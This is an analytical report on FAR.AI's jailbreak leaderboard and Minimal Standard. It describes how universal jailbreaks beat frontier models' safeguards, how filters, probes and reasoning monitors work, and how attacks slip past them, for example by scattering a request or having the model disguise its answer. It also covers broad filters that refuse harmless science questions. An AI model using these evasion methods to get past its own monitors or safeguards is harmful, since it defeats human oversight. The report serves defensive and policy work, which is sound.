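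Grok's chemical filter shows how different blocking plain requests can be from resisting jailbreaks. It blocked 28 of the 72 plain requests. If it had kept blocking those 28, an attacker could have succeeded on at most 44, but a universal jailbreak needs 54. So every universal chemical jailbreak for Grok must have got at least ten of the blocked requests past the filter. Chemistry is also Grok's cheapest domain to break by the sequential-attacker cost, although it has Grok's second-highest blocking rate.

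Anthropic's new filters explain Claude Fable 5's perfect score. The company's *System Card* (2026) describes them as triggering on whole topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, whereas its older filters looked for harmful use. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a filter goes to an older model. In the API, which FAR.AI used, it is blocked by default. No plain harmful request reached Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI learned almost nothing about how the model itself responds to one.

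The topic filters can't be the whole reason that Anthropic's models hold, though. Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic sent the questions that the new filters diverted, also withstood all 1,500 variants with older and narrower safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists four layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol: safety training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. The classifiers are new in this release, but GPT-5.5 also held in every domain without them. OpenAI tested both models against jailbreaks with the outer safeguards removed, and found them about equally robust. So the most likely explanation for chemistry, explosives and nuclear questions is that OpenAI's safety training was already good enough to resist fixed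 attacks. Gleave's experience supports this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the best models have become hard to jailbreak even when FAR.AI gets access to them without external safeguards.

The companies could settle the question by switching off one layer at a time and rerunning the attacks. This is technically easy. OpenAI disabled its biology filters so that an outside group could measure the model's knowledge, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

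Timm and colleagues recommend five defenses: independent input and output filters, monitors on the model's internal signals, monitors on its reasoning, training the model to rank instructions by their source, and testing against combined attacks. They drew these from methods that developers have described publicly and from FAR.AI's experience breaking models, and did not try to rank them by effect.

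### Filters on requests and answers

An input or output filter is usually a smaller language model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. The hard part is getting enough examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, solved this with a constitution, a written list of rules defining allowed and prohibited content. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of examples, and the developer trains the filters on them. When a new threat appears, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

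That system used one filter to check the user's message and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. It added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Anthropic's red-teamers later found two kinds of attack that beat it. One scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking text, so the input filter did not catch it. The other had the model disguise its answer, which the output filter did not catch because it had no access to the question. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier, a single filter that checks the question and answer together, because a coded answer is much easier to recognize next to the request that set up the code.

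Even successful disguises can make the model's answers less accurate. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The researchers were worried by the gap between those two scores, because an attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers added a first filter that needs less compute. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the exchange classifier. Because the filter only escalates and never refuses, it can raise many false alarms without disrupting users. In the final version, this filter is a probe, which uses almost no compute.

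| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as "serious" here if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions (75%) with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. FAR.AI also uses a 75% threshold.

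The savings in compute are clear. If the first row added the same 23% to compute as the original 2025 system, the last would add less than 1%. The gains in security are less certain because the counts are so small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, a difference at least this large in its favor would still turn up about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled (8 in 993,000), since an improvement that large would turn up by chance only about 5% of the time if they were no better. Most of the drop in refusals came before the new ideas were added. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

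No one in the bounty program broke the final system on all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These rates make FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 unsurprising. In its first round, FAR.AI made 60,000 attempts on each model. At one serious jailbreak per 198,000 attempts, it could expect to find about 0.3, so it should usually find none. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's red-teamers adapted their attacks and the system they attacked guarded a different Claude model.

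FAR.AI's advice on filters is mostly about what they miss. Timm and colleagues say filters should be able to process common encodings, structured data and text inside images, and should check the whole conversation. They also warn against relying on text filters alone.

### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to what the text is about. A probe is a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

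p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The model already computes ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

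Training a probe to work while the model is still writing is awkward. A harmful exchange often starts with a harmless greeting, but the label covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to be suspicious of greetings. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm, and they weighted each position t by

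exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ (set to 1) controls how sharply the weight concentrates. A position that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores −4. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is very costly.

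On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the best probe let through around 1.4% of attacks. It nearly matched a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, when the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But it raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

Gleave worries that probes depend on the same activations as the model's own refusals, so a trick that makes a harmful request look harmless to the model may also get past the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with an external filter's scores than two external filters' scores did with each other. This seems to conflict with Gleave's view, but they compared the probe with outside filters, not with the model it sits in, so they can both be right. Both views support pairing a probe with a filter that reads only text, as Anthropic's final system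 does. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's and the filter's scores in nearly equal parts.

OpenAI's activation classifiers work similarly. According to the security company NeuralTrust, when one detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue.

### Monitoring the model's reasoning

If Gleave could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning along with its answer. FAR.AI can usually jailbreak the model, he said, but "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. Even when the question and answer are disguised, the model generally reasons in plain language.

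Timm and colleagues suggest another reason why this might last. Users expect a model to follow instructions about the style and format of its answers, and attackers exploit this. But nobody needs the model to follow such instructions in its reasoning, so developers can train it to ignore them there.

For a second layer, Gleave would train the model to reason about whether it should refuse. This improves the decision and gives the monitor more text to check, including any reasoning that repeatedly justifies going along with a suspicious request.

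This defense has less published evidence behind it than filters do. Timm and colleagues give no detection rate. Gleave guesses that any one layer, done well, might stop 80% of attacks or more, and that the layers overlap a good deal. The overlap matters because two independent layers that each stop 80% would let 4% through (0.2 × 0.2), while two that miss exactly the same attacks would let through 20%, the same as one layer alone.

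The monitor has to read all of the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer, and a developer who relies on the monitor can't let users turn reasoning off to save money. The monitor also works only while the reasoning stays readable, and Anthropic reports that the model behind Claude Fable 5 reasons in denser language than its predecessors, with more jargon.

### Ranking instructions by their source

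A language model receives its developer's rules and its user's messages as one stream of text. Many jailbreaks exploit this by claiming authority or announcing new rules. Developers can train a model to rank instructions so that a user's message can't cancel a developer's rule. Timm and colleagues recommend combining this training with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason explicitly about conflicting instructions before it acts.

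OpenAI reports large gains on a related problem, resisting hostile instructions hidden in search results and other tool outputs. On its harder set of tests, scores rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only indirect evidence about FAR.AI's test, where the hostile text came from the user and the models had no tools. Still, both kinds of attack depend on the model giving text more authority than it deserves.

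This training adds no cost per answer, because its effects are in the model's weights. But its flaws are slow to fix. Gleave said that retraining the main model is expensive and retraining an outside filter is cheap, so developers use filters to respond to new jailbreaks. The training also causes its own false alarms. A real toxicologist can't give a chatbot any better proof of their profession than an impostor can, so a model that discounts such claims will turn both away.

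Developers can make such repairs within weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The US government restricted the model on June 12 over a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1 after addressing the problem, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, when Anthropic had just had a very strong reason to improve its cyber safeguards.

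### Testing against combined attacks

Most of the techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit fail when used alone, so a developer who tests them one at a time could conclude that a model is safe when a combination of three would break it. Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations across several languages, encodings, images, long conversations and tools, and to turn every jailbreak they find into a template for future tests.

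Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computation that would take a single A100 AI chip more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. It has also trained a model called GPT-Red to invent attacks by playing against a defender, and says it will keep searching for jailbreaks while GPT-5.6 is in use.

FAR.AI's random searches broke Grok for only about $3,650 in API fees and Gemini for about $5,000. Google and SpaceXAI could have run the same search on their own models for less. This is perhaps the best evidence that the gap between the models reflects their developers' priorities, at least in finding weaknesses.

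### The price of broad filters

Fixing weaknesses without blocking legitimate work is harder, and Anthropic gained some of its security with filters that also blocked harmless questions. In tests by the company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on graduate-level science questions when an older model answered whatever the filters blocked. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that the score fell to 56% when blocked questions counted as failures. The filters must have diverted at least 38% of those harmless questions. The same change lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index by only a fifth of a percentage point, so the damage was concentrated in a few subjects.

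Anthropic chose a broad filter deliberately. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the filter. A broad filter can thus let a developer release a model before it has had time to build a more precise one.

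OpenAI made a similar choice in cyber. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that this gets in the way of legitimate users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Coding is a large source of revenue for these companies, and much of it looks like hacking, so a wide margin loses them more revenue there than in biology. Anthropic later relaxed its cyber filters somewhat, letting Claude Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Claude Fable 5 would not do.

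### Is the gap a matter of investment?

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which they date from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT Agent that July. By the time of the test, Anthropic had run such a system publicly for about 14 months and OpenAI for about 12.

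The two companies' records fit the claim. Anthropic published its first filter design in January 2025, deployed filters in May, tried the probe-based version on real traffic in December, and added the topic filters in June 2026. The paper on the probe-based version has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. OpenAI improved its safeguards with each major release, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted organizations about two weeks before releasing it to the public.

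Both companies also had help from FAR.AI. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI, along with the British and American government institutes that test AI, for attacking versions of their system. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI update, describes work with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and strengthen its safeguards. FAR.AI found these safeguards better than those of the earlier model o3 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Outside testing is a form of investment, so this help supports FAR.AI's explanation. However, both companies had already faced FAR.AI's style of attack, which may have given them an advantage they would not have had if an unfamiliar group had run the test.

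There is less evidence about Google and SpaceXAI. Gleave said that every developer FAR.AI has examined uses some kind of layered defense, but that the depth varies widely. Google's Rohin Shah has said that several layers protect Gemini, and the blocking rates confirm at least one of them in biology, where Gemini's filter stopped 99% of plain requests, more than OpenAI's did. It stopped almost none in the other four domains. SpaceXAI's filter stopped 82% of biology requests and a good share of chemical ones, but no cyber or explosives requests.

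That pattern supports the view of Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, that the two companies know how to build strong safeguards, but it doesn't show that cost kept them from using those safeguards more widely. None of the sources reports what any of the four companies spent on safeguards, and a company might leave chemistry or cyber unfiltered because it judged the risk small or didn't want to turn away paying customers. "Investment" in FAR.AI's sense has to include a willingness to refuse business, and judging by the evidence from Claude Fable 5, lost business may be the larger part of that investment.

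Gleave estimates that the other developers would need about a year to catch up. A developer may be able to meet FAR.AI's floor sooner, since SpaceXAI eliminated Grok's universal biology jailbreaks within one update. However, FAR.AI used a set of attacks fixed in advance, and Gleave's estimate is for safeguards that outside testers would consider reasonably robust.

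## What does the Minimal Standard ask of developers, and who could enforce it?

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which has no legal force, sets a result for developers to reach and lets them choose the method. It calls for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" in every frontier model. These must be good enough that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of a listed jailbreak can "reliably elicit operational compliance" in CBRNE or cyber. Operational compliance means an answer specific enough to act on. The listed jailbreaks are the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit and their combinations.

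The Minimal Standard specifies attacks that developers must withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as "built entirely from defenses that peer developers have already deployed", but Timm and colleagues only recommend those defenses, such as filters and monitors. A developer that withstood the attacks in some other way would pass. This seems sensible, since Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have met the standard in different ways.

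### Why failing means more than passing

Timm and colleagues think it is hard to say how secure a model ought to be, because attackers differ and look for the weakest point. They find it much easier to set a minimum, which is that a model should have the defenses the industry already uses against attacks anyone can find. If a model fails, its developer can't argue that the problem is unsolved, because competitors have already found a way to block the attack that worked. Passing shows much less, because the standard leaves out many jailbreaks, many kinds of harm, and failures unrelated to misuse.

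A competitor's success proves that a developer can block an attack, but not that it can do so without refusing many harmless requests. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 also turned away a lot of harmless biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence that a developer can avoid this problem, because it withstood the chemical and explosives attacks although OpenAI's filters blocked few plain requests in those domains.

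A much stricter standard would be useless for comparing models. The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every frontier model it tested, so all of them would fail a standard that allowed no universal jailbreaks.

### What the wording leaves open

FAR.AI's definition doesn't give a number for "reliably", but the leaderboard uses a threshold of 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, with one attempt at each. A real attacker can try again. If a jailbreak works with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^m. A jailbreak that works half the time would then reach 75% with two attempts, and one that works 40% of the time would reach 78% with three. Retrying helps less in practice, because a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again. Still, a developer could pass by reducing every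 jailbreak to a 60% success rate, which would hinder a patient attacker very little.

"Readily discoverable" is just as vague, because FAR.AI doesn't specify how much searching a tester must do. "Readily" is supposed to exclude attacks that are too rare to find easily. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, too many for FAR.AI to test. The 1,000 it chose at random all failed against the stronger models, but the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks out of 100 million combinations.

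The number of variants tested could decide whether a model passes. If one variant in 5,000 works on a model, a test of 1,000 random variants has an 18% chance of finding a working one, and a test of 10,000 has an 86% chance. Any government that wanted to enforce the standard would have to specify how many variants to test.

The word "no" in the definition suggests that a single universal jailbreak means failure. But Timm and colleagues also use softer wording, writing that models should be "largely robust" to attacks that cheap automated search can find, and that any universal jailbreak in these domains "suggests a need for improved mitigations". The difference didn't matter in July, because the expert's pool contained hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each of the two weaker models.

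Luck would matter for a model with only one or two apparent universal jailbreaks, because a variant just below the threshold can pass by chance. A variant that works 70% of the time has about a one in five chance of reaching the required 54 of the 72 goals. If a model had ten such variants with independent results, it would have about a 90% chance of showing at least one universal jailbreak, even though none of the ten meets the definition. Retesting each apparent success on new requests before declaring that the model fails would remove most of these errors.

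It also matters who has to know about a jailbreak for it to count as "known", since a developer can't block an attack it has never heard of. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find. Without one, an attack could be widely known among red-teamers for months before the developer learns of it.

"Reasonable" is probably the hardest word to enforce, because a company can argue that a defense is too expensive or turns away too many legitimate users. FAR.AI therefore judges each company by what its competitors already do. This keeps the standard achievable and raises it when the leaders improve. The standard could also fall if the leaders relaxed their safeguards, as Anthropic has done to some extent in biology and cyber since July. Even then, a company's safeguards would still have to withstand the fixed set of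 techniques in Version 1.0.

### How to pass without becoming much safer

Developers can train their models against the techniques in the standard, and FAR.AI wants them to. Timm and colleagues suggest scaling the toolkit to millions of prompts to produce data for building safeguards. Training on such a broad mixture would probably help against other attacks too. But a developer could also fit its safeguards so closely to the 67 techniques that others would still work. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and could detect this by running them on models that pass the standard.

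The scoring rule has a simpler loophole. A jailbreak must succeed on 54 of a domain's 72 goals to count as universal, so a developer could pass by making 19 of the 36 Propensity goals in each domain impossible to unlock. A jailbreak could then succeed on at most 53 goals, even if it got full answers to every technical question in DeepHarm.

Propensity goals, whose harmful purpose is explicit, are the easiest to recognize and the least important to block. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave's less charitable explanation for why developers haven't made these requests harder to jailbreak is that they have neglected an easy improvement. If a developer made only that improvement, its score would rise far more than its security. FAR.AI could prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each dataset.

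A developer could also pass by refusing nearly every request.

### Who decides whether a model passes?

FAR.AI wrote the Minimal Standard, currently runs the test and publishes the ranking, and also sells testing to developers. It does not certify models, and it warns in its launch post that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". The published standard has no appeals process and no rule about how long a result stays valid, even though a developer can change a hosted model's filters at any time. This arrangement is acceptable for a public ranking, but a regulator would need at least an independent tester and an expiry date for results.

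Developers are unlikely to enforce the standard on each other. Gleave described a FAR.AI workshop that considered whether companies should notify one another before training models that reason in a form people can't read. Companies would have had to reveal only that they were doing so, not how, but the proposal still met resistance because they feared leaking intellectual property. He concluded that the industry will probably need a third party. Checking a competitor's safeguards would require far more access than the proposed notification.

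MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has designed a jailbreak test to give auditors evidence under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. Under this arrangement, one body writes the standard, another tests the model and a third audits the company. But the standard covers management processes, so a company could be certified and still sell a model that is cheap to jailbreak.

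### Two other approaches to judging safeguards

GovAI, an AI policy research center, and the UK AI Security Institute have each proposed ways to judge safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for what companies should report. The Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes its plan, gathers evidence, plans how to reassess the safeguards after release, and explains why it concludes that all this is sufficient.

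| | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | GovAI's proposal | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | CBRNE and cyber | Biological misuse | Misuse in general |
| What an evaluator measures | Whether listed jailbreaks reliably get harmful help | Performance on shared benchmarks, ease of bypass, the model's performance after a bypass, and harmless requests blocked | Whether the evidence meets the developer's stated requirements |
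| Does the bar rise with capability? | Not directly, though FAR.AI will revise the attacks | Yes | Only if the developer's requirements do |
| Who does the testing? | FAR.AI | Mainly developers, who report in a common format | Mainly developers |

GovAI's most useful addition is to ask developers to specify how their safeguards will get stronger as a model provides more biological uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get without the model. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, but one repeats textbook biology while the other can work out why an experiment failed. FAR.AI would score their safeguards the same, while under GovAI's approach the second model would need better ones. FAR.AI couldn't adopt such a rule yet, because it doesn't measure whether answers are correct or how much they would help an attacker.

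GovAI also wants companies to report on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Claude Fable 5, for example, handles blocked questions differently in Anthropic's apps and in the API, so a single score can't describe both. GovAI recommends loosening restrictions for scientists whose legitimate work looks dangerous, after vetting them and with closer oversight.

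However, the proposal covers only biology, the one domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in any of the four models. It would not have revealed the chemical and explosives weaknesses of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GovAI also acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete, because current evaluations mostly leave out account controls and monitoring after release. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all these measures and show which kinds of attacker a system can withstand. FAR.AI's test could supply part of the evidence for the lowest level.

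The UK principles are more flexible than either, so a developer that sets itself undemanding requirements could follow all five steps and still release a model with weak safeguards. Adding the Minimal Standard to those requirements would partly fix this, because the safeguards would have to withstand attacks that someone else had chosen. The AI Security Institute also evaluates safeguards itself, so it can challenge a developer's conclusions with its own results.

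### Should anyone be forced to comply?

When WIRED covered the leaderboard's launch, Gleave told the magazine that the results showed a need for standards imposed from outside. He said that "AI models right now are less regulated than restaurants" and called it "nonsense" to rely on voluntary commitments and expect companies to regulate themselves.

The companies' records partly support Gleave. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, lists twelve companies that have published policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks. All four developers on the leaderboard are among them, so Google and SpaceXAI had written policies when their safeguards broke. But Anthropic and OpenAI built much stronger safeguards without a law requiring resistance to jailbreaks. So voluntary action can work, though a government can't count on every company to take it. Gleave also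 has an interest in mandatory testing, since it would increase demand for FAR.AI's services.

Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford who specializes in AI policy, said that the measures Anthropic and OpenAI use should be the default for all models, and asked why only some companies use them. If "measures" means particular tools, her proposal could spread the benefits of those tools but also their faults, such as the breadth of Anthropic's biology filter. A rule based on results, like FAR.AI's, would let each company look for a less disruptive way to comply.

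Anthropic credited its "sustained investment" in safeguards, and its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the company keeps changing its systems as attacks become more sophisticated. He did not say whether other companies should have to match its safeguards. Google DeepMind commented on the severity of the jailbreaks but not on regulation. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to WIRED's request for comment.

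*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that on June 2 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework covering the most capable AI systems. That same week, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Supporting a federal framework doesn't commit OpenAI to FAR.AI's standard. But OpenAI would have little to lose from that standard because, as far as FAR.AI could tell, GPT-5.6 Sol already meets it, while two competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

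### Which laws and agreements could carry the standard?

None of the main laws and agreements appears to refer to the Minimal Standard. The California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice predate it, and an Illinois law on audits was already in progress when FAR.AI published it. The White House accord came two months later, but its reported terms don't mention the standard.

#### Public procurement

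FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition for buying AI. A government could do this without passing a new law. The API fees for a random search like FAR.AI's would be only a few thousand dollars per model. Officials would need the unredacted report, which they can request, to know exactly which attacks to run.

The contract would have to cover the public version of the model. Otherwise, a company could put strong safeguards on the copy it sells to a government department, whose employees are unlikely attackers, and leave the public version unchanged. Procurement also has no effect on a developer that doesn't want government business.

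FAR.AI also proposes that governments use its results to decide where to spend limited testing budgets. Based on the July results, Grok and Gemini outside biology would come first. This use would be the easiest to defend, because an agency would only have to trust FAR.AI enough to investigate further.

#### State laws

California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety reports, but companies can describe their safeguards in their own terms, which is the problem the leaderboard was meant to solve. California also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their safety plans. The Minimal Standard is not yet any of these. If an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum adopted it, large developers covered by California's law would have a reason to address it.

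Illinois will require outside auditors to evaluate companies' safety practices. This could have more effect, depending on what the auditors have to check. They might never try a jailbreak if they only have to confirm that a company follows its own policy, but if they have to test the safeguards, they could start with FAR.AI's attacks.

#### The EU's code of practice

The EU comes closest to legally requiring models to resist jailbreaks. Its AI Act places obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice completed in July 2025 provides one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. All four developers on the leaderboard signed that chapter, though xAI, now SpaceXAI, declined to sign the others. The European Commission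 can fine companies that violate the Act's obligations.

The code doesn't define "sufficiently robust" with a number or a list of attacks, and the Minimal Standard could help define it. A company would have trouble arguing that its safeguards are sufficiently robust if they fail against well-known techniques that its competitors block. FAR.AI's methods may reach the regulator anyway, because it works on evaluations for the EU AI Office.

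Gleave thinks something similar could work between the United States and China, if each country makes access to its market depend on common safety standards. He doubts the two would agree to pause development.

#### Federal action in the United States

When the leaderboard came out, the US government had no specific safety requirements for frontier models, but it had other ways to influence developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such agreements give officials information but don't oblige companies to fix the problems officials find. xAI's Grok 4.5 came out about two months after that report with weak safeguards in four of FAR.AI's five domains.

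The government can also act forcefully, as it did in June when it used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not restricted, had universal jailbreaks in four domains. With a shared standard, officials could at least have checked whether competing models had similar weaknesses before restricting only one company's model.

#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, so the accord covers every developer on the leaderboard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator,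 and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

The companies later agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
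| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing. The January standards are internal, so a company with weak safeguards could set itself easy standards and meet them.

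It is also unclear whether the auditors will test jailbreaks. According to Mascellino, the accord's controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, which could include misuse by customers. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* concentrates on models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes a model misbehaving on its own. An auditor could test thoroughly for that without learning whether a user can jailbreak the same model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon. The reported list of risks also omits radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, although jailbreaks worked on Grok and Gemini in those domains too.

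The administration seems unlikely to make the standard compulsory soon. Its AI task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), whose headline suggests that avoiding overregulation is a priority. The accord does allow for its measures to become law eventually, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

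For now, Google and SpaceXAI could voluntarily adopt the Minimal Standard as one of their internal standards in January and have their auditors run the test. They would need to let the auditors publish the results, or the public would again have to rely on the companies' own claims about how well their safeguards work.

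## Is frontier AI only as safe as its least-protected model?

The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This is close to true for harm that many models could help with, such as conventional bomb-making, but less true for harm that only the most capable models could help with. In the post itself, FAR.AI writes more carefully that security depends greatly on "the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models".

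The argument needs three premises:

- Attackers can reach several models.
- An attacker whom one model refuses will try another.
- The models are close enough in dangerous ability that one can replace another.

If all three hold, good safeguards at one company mostly send attackers to its competitors.

### What Boko Haram's fighters did

The best evidence on how attackers use several models comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The list includes products from all four companies on the leaderboard.

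Both of the group's main factions had specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the size of these units at five to 20 people. Contacts linked to the Islamic State helped from outside Nigeria.

Attackers don't need an organization of that size to reach several models. The German broadcaster DW reported that extremists on Telegram share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Services such as OpenRouter resell access to many developers' models through a single interface. FAR.AI buys much of its access through such services, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he doubts the developers know who is sending the requests.

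The evidence that they switch models after a refusal is weaker. ASIS International writes that operatives mix and match tools, so that a second model may answer what the first refused, but it doesn't attribute this to any interviewee. According to HSToday, trained users worked around the restrictions, asked outside trainers for help, or moved to a new account if the old one was blocked or had become risky. The new account may still have used the same model. None of these reports says how often a refusal led fighters to switch models, or which assistant gave them the most dangerous answers.

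The study may also understate how much switching between models to expect now. It covers 2023 and 2024, with one fighter able to describe use as late as 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Nearly all the reported use therefore came before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defenses in mid-2025. One commander said a false pretext was enough to get past restrictions. Fighters who could do that had little reason to switch models, but they would have more reason now.

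### Attackers who didn't look for the weakest model

Other documented cases fit the argument less well. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign against 17 organizations. Timm and colleagues cite a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters. Both cases involve earlier models from the companies that did best on the leaderboard. Some attackers probably use whichever assistant they already know, or the one best at the job.

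These cases are a biased sample, however. A company that monitors its users can find misuse and report it publicly, but no company has a record of the conversation when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

Research on cybercrime suggests that attackers refused by one model may not always find a good substitute. According to Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026), researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde studied more than 100 million posts from underground forums. They found that most cybercriminals were struggling to get much out of AI, and that the major chatbots' safeguards limited some harmful uses. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, apparently describing the same study, adds that by late 2024 most jailbreaks for mainstream models stopped working within a week. Open models stayed jailbroken indefinitely, but forum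 users found them slow, demanding to run and out of date.

So these criminals already had open models that would never refuse them, and many still couldn't make good use of AI. But those models were much weaker than today's open models.

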